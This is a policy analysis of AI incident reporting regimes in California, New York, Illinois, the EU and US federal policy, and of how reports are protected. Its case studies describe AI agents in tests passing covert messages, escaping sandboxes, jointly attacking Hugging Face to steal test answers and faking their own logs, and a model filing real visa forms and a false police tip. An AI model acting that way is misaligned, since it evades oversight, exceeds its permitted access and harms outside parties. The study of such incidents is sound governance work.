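New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026 that aligned several definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories of incident as California's law and requires the same brief report.

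The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the Act lets that office consider requiring further information after an incident.

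New York also exempts the reports from its public-records law, and the exemption still applies when the office shares a report with another government body. But the office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the Act. RAISE bars private lawsuits over violations of the Act but preserves existing rights, so someone injured by a model can still sue over the injury. It has no clause inviting developers to report other incidents and no whistleblower section like California's.

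Illinois enacted a similar law on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, so a prosecutor's office receives every report from the start. The law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028.

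### The EU: two duties and one rule on confidentiality

The EU's AI Act treats companies that develop the most powerful models separately from those that supply AI for sensitive uses. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must also report possible corrective measures, which SB 53 does not require.

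Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

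Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities to keep what they learn confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security. It covers information they obtain in carrying out their tasks, so a voluntary report gets the same protection as a mandatory one. But the authorities can use either kind to enforce the Act.

| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
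|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly for national law |
| Is a report on an incident outside the duty equally confidential? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

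The fines matter because none of these laws reduces the liability a report can create in court. The earlier calculation assumed $20 million of liability. With a $1 million fine like California's, an unprotected report was worthwhile only if the incident had a more than 95% chance of surfacing anyway. New York's higher maximum fine lowers that threshold to 87%. In the EU, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a $300 million fine, which would lower the threshold to about 6%.

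A regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for one missing report, so the real European figure would be higher. A large enough fine can still do much of what a use bar does to get a report filed, but it does less to make the company include a damaging detail that it expects nobody to discover.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first prominent test of these laws came in summer 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

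OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told the August hearing that agents in separate test environments had improvised a way to pass messages through shared software. They also exploited a flaw to reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found this message board and 700 joined the attack, in effect to steal the answers to the test. It also cited a report by METR, an AI research nonprofit, which found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

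Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. It clearly falls outside three of the four categories. No injuries were reported, and although an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the events that can create a catastrophic risk, the reported harm was far below the scale the law requires.

The category for deception is harder to rule out. Agents that fake their logs are arguably subverting their developer's monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. The remaining element, whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", is debatable. Snow did not say which element was missing, and METR's report appeared about two weeks after he spoke. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every security incident at an AI company.

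OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, such as death or serious damage to property, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, also gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Article 78's confidentiality rules apply whether or not the report was required, whereas in California an account that OpenAI volunteered to Cal OES would have had weaker protection than one the law required.

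This follows from sorting incidents by harm. The Institute of Medicine sorted hospital incidents the same way, but it wanted Congress to protect voluntary reports. SB 53 also sorts incidents by harm but doesn't protect the voluntary reports. The NRC avoids the problem by requiring reports of some near misses too.

The breach was hard to conceal because the victim noticed it, but its history was much easier to keep private. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but that the outside researchers it invited, from METR and Redwood Research, could examine only June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to assess the relevant safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A company that volunteers information can set terms like these. But a mandatory report might not have revealed much more, because SB 53's short form would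 not have required OpenAI to say what it knew in May.

### Disclosure without protection

Companies disclosed some incidents without a promise of legal protection. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified those organisations and made the incidents public. Meta also disclosed an incident.

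This is reasonable evidence against the strongest form of the inducement view, that companies volunteer nothing without protection. It also shows a drawback of secrecy, because Anthropic searched its logs after reading about someone else's failure. A confidential report of that failure to Cal OES would not have prompted the search unless the office had passed the lesson on.

But voluntary disclosure was incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the AI firms themselves. A company that knows its victim may speak first has a good reason to disclose, whatever its legal protections. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive because it found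 the intrusions by searching its own records. But customers and lawmakers were already watching both companies by then, and a firm that finds a similar problem under less scrutiny may behave differently.

Other American law did not clearly fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes two existing duties: public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour causes neither kind of incident.

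### What is known about filings and implementation

Nobody has published a count of reports under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow at the hearing whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but did not say how many reports had arrived. She had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

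Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because companies might be hiding or missing incidents, or no incident might have crossed the high threshold. Past practice gives some reason for concern. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 AI companies studied by Bommasani's group at Stanford regularly carried out incident reports.

Cal OES must produce anonymised, combined summaries each year starting January 1, 2027. New York's annual summaries start a year later. Removing names may not hide which company was involved, because only a handful of companies train models this large. If a summary described one distinctive cyberattack, many readers would know whose model it was. Cal OES may therefore have to choose between protecting the company's anonymity and giving other developers enough detail to learn from.

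Early assessments support the general approach. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but they think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach, the year's best-known AI incident, supports that concern because the state office responsible for such incidents had no right to a report on it.

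Several parties have pushed to lower the threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a legal duty to disclose attacks by AI agents, and OpenAI called for stronger rules on August 21. GovAI recommends covering near misses and piloting safe harbors for early, candid reports. In November, a state report announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended expanding incident reporting, along with independent safety testing and emergency shutdown powers.

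If legislators widened the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like the Hugging Face breach, reports of those events would become mandatory and automatically gain the public-records exemption. A company would then have to report an embarrassing near miss to a state that could use the account against it. Unless legislators also barred that use, the company would have good reason to disclose as little as possible in its "short and plain statement".

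## US federal policy in late 2026: from a demand to report to a safe harbor

No US federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report that its model broke out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The White House nonetheless told developers in October 2026 that reporting was "not optional". By December it was telling federal agencies to reduce the legal risk for companies that report voluntarily.

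### Twenty visa applications

The best-known incident behind the October demand harmed nobody. During a test, Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

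Anthropic discovered this and several other incidents in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the White House on October 9, then published a report that evening, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The report did not name the government agencies involved. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) attributes this to requests for anonymity from some of the affected parties. Confidentiality can therefore suit the victim of an AI incident as well as the developer.

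In July, an Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and a promise of leniency does little to help a company notice incidents sooner.

### A demand without a legal duty

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI. Its leaders answered Anthropic's disclosure with the first of four federal steps:

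| Date in 2026 | Step | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9 | The task force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately | AI developers | A press statement that names no penalty |
| October 16 | Three agencies publish practices for handling incidents in training and testing | AI developers | Voluntary guidance |
| Mid-November | The task force urges at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for voluntary reports | Federal agencies | A recommendation |
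| December 7 | A presidential memo tells agencies to encourage voluntary reports | Federal agencies | An instruction within the executive branch |

In their October statement, the president's advisers called reporting "a critical national security obligation" and warned that they would not tolerate delay. But they can't create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. Such a duty has to come from a statute, a regulation that a statute authorises, or a contract, and the statement cited no statute or regulation.

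It relied instead on an accord that the White House and several AI companies had signed on September 29. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented this approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

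So the demand probably created no legal duty, and a report made in response to it was still voluntary. In the earlier calculation, the fine for not reporting was still zero.

Officials could still put pressure on a company that ignored them. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the threatened consequences as "unspecified" and notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules. But liability law punishes a developer for the harm, whether or not the developer reports it. Threatening to enforce that law more strictly raises the expected penalty if the harm is discovered, but adds no separate penalty for failing to report it. If the company expects to avoid detection, the threat may even discourage it from reporting. The threat may also be weak, because lawyers disagree about who is liable when an AI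 agent causes harm, and the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the task force. His commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might pursue a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. It would have a much harder case against a developer that had promised nothing. Federal law also makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, even in a voluntary report. That deters false explanations, but a developer reporting voluntarily has much more freedom to leave things out.

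The European Union had a stronger legal basis than the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and the office judged the account insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still disputed whether the AI Act required that report, but the Act at least gives the office a duty to enforce and a power to investigate, while the Force identified neither.

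The October statement also offered developers nothing in return for a report, neither secrecy nor protection from prosecutors. The task force expected "full transparency" to the public and full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement.

### A request for frank reports

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for developers. These cover what the agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also opened channels for reporting control near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

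SB 53 requires a short and plain statement, but the agencies want developers to reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. Hoefer points out that a candid account might set out what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. That would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Maine protects the root cause analyses that it requires hospitals to submit, but voluntary federal guidance can't create such a privilege.

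Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a leader of the task force, is designing a separate system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force has 120 days from adopting its charter on October 15 to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Even if Michael's system is ready by then, developers will still need to know what the government may do with their reports.

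### Who would get the relief

Accounts of the November recommendation disagree about whom the task force wanted to help. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article from Emergent, which sells AI software tools, describes relief for AI companies that disclose their own incidents. On that reading, the task force had replaced its October threat to developers with an offer of relief.

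Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, instead describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which draws on Reuters, also distinguishes organisations that are attacked from AI developers. At a meeting on November 12, the task force discussed how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences. Michael separately discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

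The second reading is more convincing. Emergent dates the meeting to November 14, a Saturday, but elsewhere calls it the Thursday meeting. More importantly, the task force argued that current cybersecurity standards may be outdated because AI has made attacks more dangerous, which is a reason to forgive a bank whose defences failed but not a developer whose model attacked the bank.

The December memo may apply more broadly. Clayton addressed it to owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). In the Korean report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, 정 (2026) describes it as covering individuals and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident to help repair damage and prevent more. A developer could try to fit that description,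 but it shouldn't count on relief that officials appear to have designed for victims.

The Hugging Face breach shows how the two roles can overlap. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which was clearly a victim, but they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI could ask for leniency over its weak defences, and a regulator could still hold it responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

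The relief would probably not cover the visa applications. In the memo, the White House told agencies to review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting", according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). The model filled in a public form that it was not supposed to use, but it did not hack the State Department, so this looks like a control incident rather than a cybersecurity incident. The relief may therefore not help a developer that reports the kind of event that prompted the October demand.

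### What an executive promise can and can't stop

Presidential memos bind officials but not courts. They usually include a clause, like the one in a presidential memorandum of February 25, 2015, stating that they do not create "any right or benefit" enforceable against the government. If the December memo includes such a clause, a company could not sue an agency for ignoring the memo. The company would have to rely on whatever policy or rule each agency adopted in response.

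| Who might act on a voluntary report | What the memo can do |
|---|---|
| A federal agency that could fine the company | Lead it to waive or reduce the penalty, where its statute allows |
| An injured person who sues | Nothing directly, because only a statute or a court's rules can keep the report out of evidence |
| A state attorney general | Nothing, because the memo instructs only federal agencies |
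| A journalist who requests the report | Lead the agency to promise confidentiality, which would strengthen its case for withholding the report |
| A later administration | Nothing, because a new president can withdraw the memo |

The last row matters because agencies can seek penalties long after a report. Federal agencies generally have five years from a violation to seek a civil fine, so they could seek one for a January 2027 violation until January 2032, three years after the current presidential term ends. A company could argue that a penalty would be unfair because it had relied on an official promise, but courts rarely hold the government to informal assurances.

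It is also unclear how long the relief would last. In November, the task force asked for at least 12 months of flexibility. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), the December memo calls on agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging reports. In the Korean account, the 12 months are a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. If so, a company that reports in January might do so before its regulator has promised any relief.

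The memo's value to a company depends on how much of its liability comes from federal regulators. Suppose again that an incident creates $20 million of liability, and that reporting it voluntarily removes the federal part but makes the company certain to pay the rest.

| Company | Federal penalties | Private claims and state penalties | Cost of a report under the memo | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
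|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly exposed to lawsuits | $5 million | $15 million | $15 million | 75% |
| Mostly exposed to federal regulators | $15 million | $5 million | $5 million | 25% |

Banks and power companies may be closer to the second case, since federal regulators supervise their cybersecurity. AI developers are probably closer to the first, because no federal agency has general power to regulate AI safety. Even if the memo covers developers, it would remove little of the risk they face.

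Agencies could strengthen the promise by putting it in a regulation, which is harder for a later administration to undo. The News International describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 information-sharing Act. However, neither an agency nor the president can replace that Act's protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims.

### Why the memo follows the inducement view

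The December memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. This scope matches the inducement view almost exactly, because the government offers leniency only for information it could not otherwise expect to receive.

The memo also leaves companies responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report and for strengthening their defences. The government offers leniency on penalties in exchange for information because it wants companies to fix the problem, so excusing them from the repair would defeat the purpose. The FAA takes a similar approach with manufacturers and airlines that disclose their own violations.

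Someone who holds the candor view would object that the line leaves out the most serious incidents. Suppose a power company suffers a major attack that it must report to its regulator, and also notices a failed intrusion that it need not report. Under the memo, the regulator might treat the company leniently over the failed intrusion, but the company would gain nothing by being frank about the major attack. Congress decided the opposite in CIRCIA, which will protect both reports to CISA once its reporting duties begin. The November recommendation also called for stronger protection of infrastructure operators from punitive regulation, which went somewhat beyond the inducement view.

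The line also creates a problem for a company that isn't sure whether it has to report. If it calls its report voluntary and a regulator later decides that a rule required it, the company may have admitted a violation without qualifying for leniency. The October demand makes this worse for developers, because officials told them that reporting was not optional and then offered leniency only for voluntary reports. The best reading is that the demand created no duty to report, so a developer's report is still voluntary, but a developer would want written confirmation from an agency before filing.

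### What private schemes can promise

Companies can also exchange information without the government. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. A member that learned of a competitor's security flaw could fix the same flaw in its own model but could not use the information in a sales pitch.

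The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has published no figures that would let outsiders check this. Its agreement also has a narrower purpose than an incident reporting law, since it helps developers warn each other but does not inform the public or injured people of what happened.

A contract can stop members from misusing each other's information, but it can't bind people who didn't sign it. A claimant could still demand a shared report in discovery, and a regulator with the power to compel documents could ask for it. The Frontier Model Forum had to design its exchange to comply with antitrust law because it couldn't exempt its members. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to regulators, and argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels.

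The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would face the same limit. A private exchange can remove names, restrict access and refuse to publish, but it can't waive a fine or keep a document out of court. To protect its members, it would need a promise from each regulator that could fine them, as NASA has from the FAA, and a statute to shield them from lawsuits.

Removing company names from the reports would do little to hide who filed them, because so few companies train the most advanced models. Unlike most of INPO's early members, these companies would also be giving their reports to direct rivals.

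## Two-tier designs for AI reports, tested on one incident

The table compares the main reporting regimes. "No" means that the reporting law itself does not grant the protection.

| Regime and tier | Who files | Kept from the public? | Kept out of lawsuits? | Kept out of enforcement? | Penalty waived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, mandatory | Airlines and other operators | No | No | No | No |
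| US aviation, voluntary (NASA) | Individuals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| EU aviation, both tiers | Individuals, then employers | Mostly | National law decides | Yes, for individuals | Yes, for inadvertent breaches known only from reports |
| US hospitals, mandatory | Hospitals | Varies by state | Usually not | No | No |
| US hospitals, voluntary | Hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
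| US railways, mandatory | Railroads | No | Yes | No | No |
| US medical devices, mandatory | Hospitals | Only the hospital's name | Yes | No | No |
| US medical devices, mandatory | Manufacturers | No | No | No | No |
| US nuclear power, mandatory | Plant operators | No | No | No | No |
| US nuclear power, voluntary (INPO) | The industry's institute | Yes | No | No | No |
| CIRCIA, both tiers | Companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
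| California and New York AI laws, mandatory | Developers | Yes | No | No | No |
| California AI law, voluntary | Developers | Unclear | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, both tiers | Developers and suppliers | Yes | No | No | No |
| White House memo of December 2026, voluntary | Companies | Each agency decides | No | Each agency decides | Each agency decides |

Who files the report best explains which regimes waive penalties. American and European aviation law waive them mainly for individuals, who can lose a career over one mistake. Companies rarely get more than a bar on using their reports against them, and where the FAA or the December memo offers them leniency, they still have to fix the problem.

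Much of the rest depends on how easily a regulator can find a hidden incident. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, so it can publish operators' reports and still expect to receive them. A company can hide a ransom payment much more easily, and CIRCIA protects reports of those payments. Railways are an exception, because Congress has kept railroads' reports out of damages suits since 1901 even though a derailment is hard to hide.

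It also matters whether injured people need the report. Patients who sue can usually obtain the reports that states require hospitals to file, but not voluntary reports, many of which concern near misses. Where Congress has kept reports out of court, it has generally still let claimants use the underlying records and call the witnesses.

These factors don't explain everything. American and French airline captains do the same job, but when the law requires them to give an account of an accident, only the French captain gets protection for it. Legislators in the two places reached different conclusions about candor.

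For frontier AI, the factors conflict. The filer is a large company, which is a reason not to waive penalties, but the report may still merit protection because outsiders can rarely see a failure inside a test environment. If the failure affects someone outside that environment, however, that person may need the developer's records to prove anything.

### What the AI proposals say about protection

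The idea of combining reporting tiers for AI predates most AI reporting laws. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed three tiers. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, anyone could volunteer reports of other incidents, and a separate channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. They thought voluntary reporting might reduce resistance to mandatory reporting. Their recommendations do not include immunity for filers or a bar on using reports in court.

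Wei and Heim find a consensus in the safety literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it harmed no one. They note that such reports could be mandatory. They also advise legislators to decide in advance what liability a report creates and whether claimants can obtain the report.

But they doubt that AI developers would join a scheme like NASA's just because it offered confidentiality. NASA runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Evidently, a trusted recipient is not enough if companies see no benefit in reporting.

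GovAI would require developers to report near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use, and would pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. If a safe harbor covered those near misses, it would protect reports the law compels, and on the inducement view such reports don't need protection. Developers could get some leniency but would still face scrutiny, because GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that they have fixed the failure.

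In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis, inspired by aviation, to improve the AI Act's reporting rules by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. Ansari adds that when the same body plays several roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

"Separating reporting from liability" could mean a use bar, enforcement immunity or just a different recipient, so a legislature would have to choose.

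Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to determine what reports on compromised AI agents should contain. They cite European aviation to show that reporting can be both mandatory and non-punitive, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. But European aviation law mainly protects individuals, whereas the duty in Article 73 falls on the company that supplies the system.

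Pustozerova and colleagues also recommend that standardised reports replace narrative with fairly coarse categories to protect privacy. That would make reports safer to share but remove the explanation that the candor view is meant to obtain. They also suggest different levels of detail for publication, technical reconstruction and court cases, which could preserve that explanation. The regulator might receive the full account while the public sees only the categories.

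*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This protection offers little if it covers only suits over the act of filing, but goes further than any regime in the table if it covers liability for the incident the report reveals. IAPS also suggests that developers who join a reporting framework pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The deposit would give them a financial reason to report without waiving any penalty.

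The industry has its own proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, wants participating companies to disclose certain failures by AI agents and preserve detailed records. They would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a news site. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the exchange as confidential and focused on learning, and says it would not change existing legal obligations. Members would therefore have to report to SAFE even though the law would not require it.

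Other proposals rely less on legal protection. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend strong standards on conflicts of interest and systems that make reporting easier. These measures could reduce the effort of reporting, but they won't remove a developer's worry about a $20 million claim.

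### Four designs

These proposals give a legislature at least four ways to protect a mandatory tier and a voluntary one. In the comparison below, "full protection" means an exemption from public-records laws, a bar on using the report in lawsuits or enforcement, and immunity from enforcement for the violation the report reveals. It never stops anyone from using other evidence to prove the same facts in a lawsuit.

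| Design | Mandatory report | Voluntary report |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary-only | No protection | Full protection |
| Equal | Full protection | Full protection |
| Split | Public-records exemption and use bars, but no immunity | Full protection |
| Conditional | Full protection if timely and complete; none if late, false or obtained by subpoena | Same |

The voluntary-only design resembles American aviation law, and the equal design resembles European aviation law, although both laws mainly shield individuals from penalties. The split design combines CIRCIA's restrictions on how reports can be used with a waiver for those who report voluntarily. The conditional design borrows CIRCIA's treatment of subpoenaed information and medical device law's exception for false reports.

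### The incident

Suppose an AI law requires developers to file a report within 72 hours if an agent enters someone else's computer system and causes "significant harm". The fine for not filing is $1 million. The law also requires developers to secure their test environments, and the penalty for failing to do so is $5 million.

On Monday morning, an engineer at a large developer reads the logs from a weekend test of an AI agent. The agent was supposed to attack a practice network, but a misconfigured connection let it reach the internet. It guessed a password, entered a freight company's scheduling system and opened a file of customer records. The logs don't show whether it copied the file, and the freight company hasn't noticed. A month earlier, the engineer had warned her manager by email that the test network was open.

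The developer probably has to report if the agent copied the file, but probably not if the agent only opened it. The developer has until Thursday and may not know by then which happened. Existing laws could create similar doubts. Article 73 of the AI Act, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, applies when an incident causes certain kinds of harm, not merely when someone compromises a system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers a model's whole life, not just its public release, according to the law firm guide act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code, the developer therefore could not rule out reporting just because this was a test.

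The dollar amounts follow the earlier examples. The incident creates $20 million of liability, made up of $15 million in private claims and a $5 million penalty for the open network. If the developer says nothing, the incident has a 10% chance of coming to light. Staying silent therefore costs the developer $2 million on average if it had no duty to report, and $2.1 million if it did.

The test needs two more assumptions. A protected report leaves the chance of private claims at 10%, because nobody outside the agency learns of the incident from it. A regulator that has read the report but can't use it has a 50% chance of proving the violation from other evidence, because it knows where to look.

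| Design | Cost of a mandatory report | Cost of a voluntary report | Saving from the voluntary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary-only | $20 million | $1.5 million | $18.5 million |
| Equal | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |
| Split | $4 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Conditional, if timely and complete | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |
| Conditional, if late or false | $20 million | $20 million | None |

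The designs also differ in what they leave to the regulator and the freight company. "Other evidence" here means the freight company's server logs, the developer's logs, the engineer's email and her testimony.

| Design | What the developer is likely to file | What the regulator may do about the open network | What the freight company can use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary-only | A report labelled voluntary, or nothing | Fine the developer only if the report was mandatory | Other evidence, plus the report if it was mandatory |
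| Equal | A report, but not necessarily a full one | Order repairs but not impose a fine | Other evidence |
| Split | A report labelled voluntary, or nothing if the duty clearly applies | Fine the developer if the report was mandatory and other evidence proves the violation | Other evidence |
| Conditional | A full report by Thursday, if the developer trusts the regulator to accept it as complete | Order repairs, and impose a fine only if the developer loses its protection | Other evidence, plus the report if the developer loses its protection |

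Under the voluntary-only design, classifying the report as voluntary saves the developer $18.5 million, so the developer has a strong reason to decide that the agent caused no significant harm. The design can also deter an honest developer from reporting. If the developer files a voluntary report and the regulator later decides that it was mandatory, the developer loses the protection and its cost rises from $1.5 million to $20 million. If the developer thinks there is more than about a 3% chance of this, staying silent is cheaper. The design may therefore discourage the voluntary reports closest to the threshold, which probably include the most serious.

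The equal design removes this problem because mandatory and voluntary reports get the same protection, but it does little to improve the report's contents. The developer is equally protected whether or not it mentions the engineer's warning, so it may well leave the warning out to protect its reputation. The regulator also can't fine the developer for the open network, even if it later finds the email and learns that a manager ignored a clear warning.

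The split design keeps filing worthwhile under much more uncertainty than the voluntary-only one does. A developer that isn't sure whether it has to report still saves money by filing if the chance of losing the voluntary label is below about 21%. But if the duty clearly applies, reporting costs $4 million, compared with $2.1 million for staying silent.

The legislature could improve this by also barring the use of information "derived" from the report, as the FAA's rule does for pilots. If that reduced the regulator's chance of proving the violation to 10%, a mandatory report would cost the developer $2 million, slightly less than staying silent. The developer would then face little more risk of a penalty than if it had hidden the incident, so the split design would not be very different from immunity.

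Only the conditional design gives the developer a financial reason to mention the email, because omitting it would put all the developer's protection at risk. But the developer's choice also depends on how the regulator defines "complete". If the developer thinks the regulator is more than about 3% likely to reject an honest report as incomplete, it is better off filing nothing.

A safer rule would remove protection only if the developer knowingly withheld or falsified something important, because developers may file inaccurate reports without knowing it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate their own logs, and Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators. A developer deceived by its own agent has not been dishonest, though it should have to correct the report when it learns the truth.

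### The freight company has to find out

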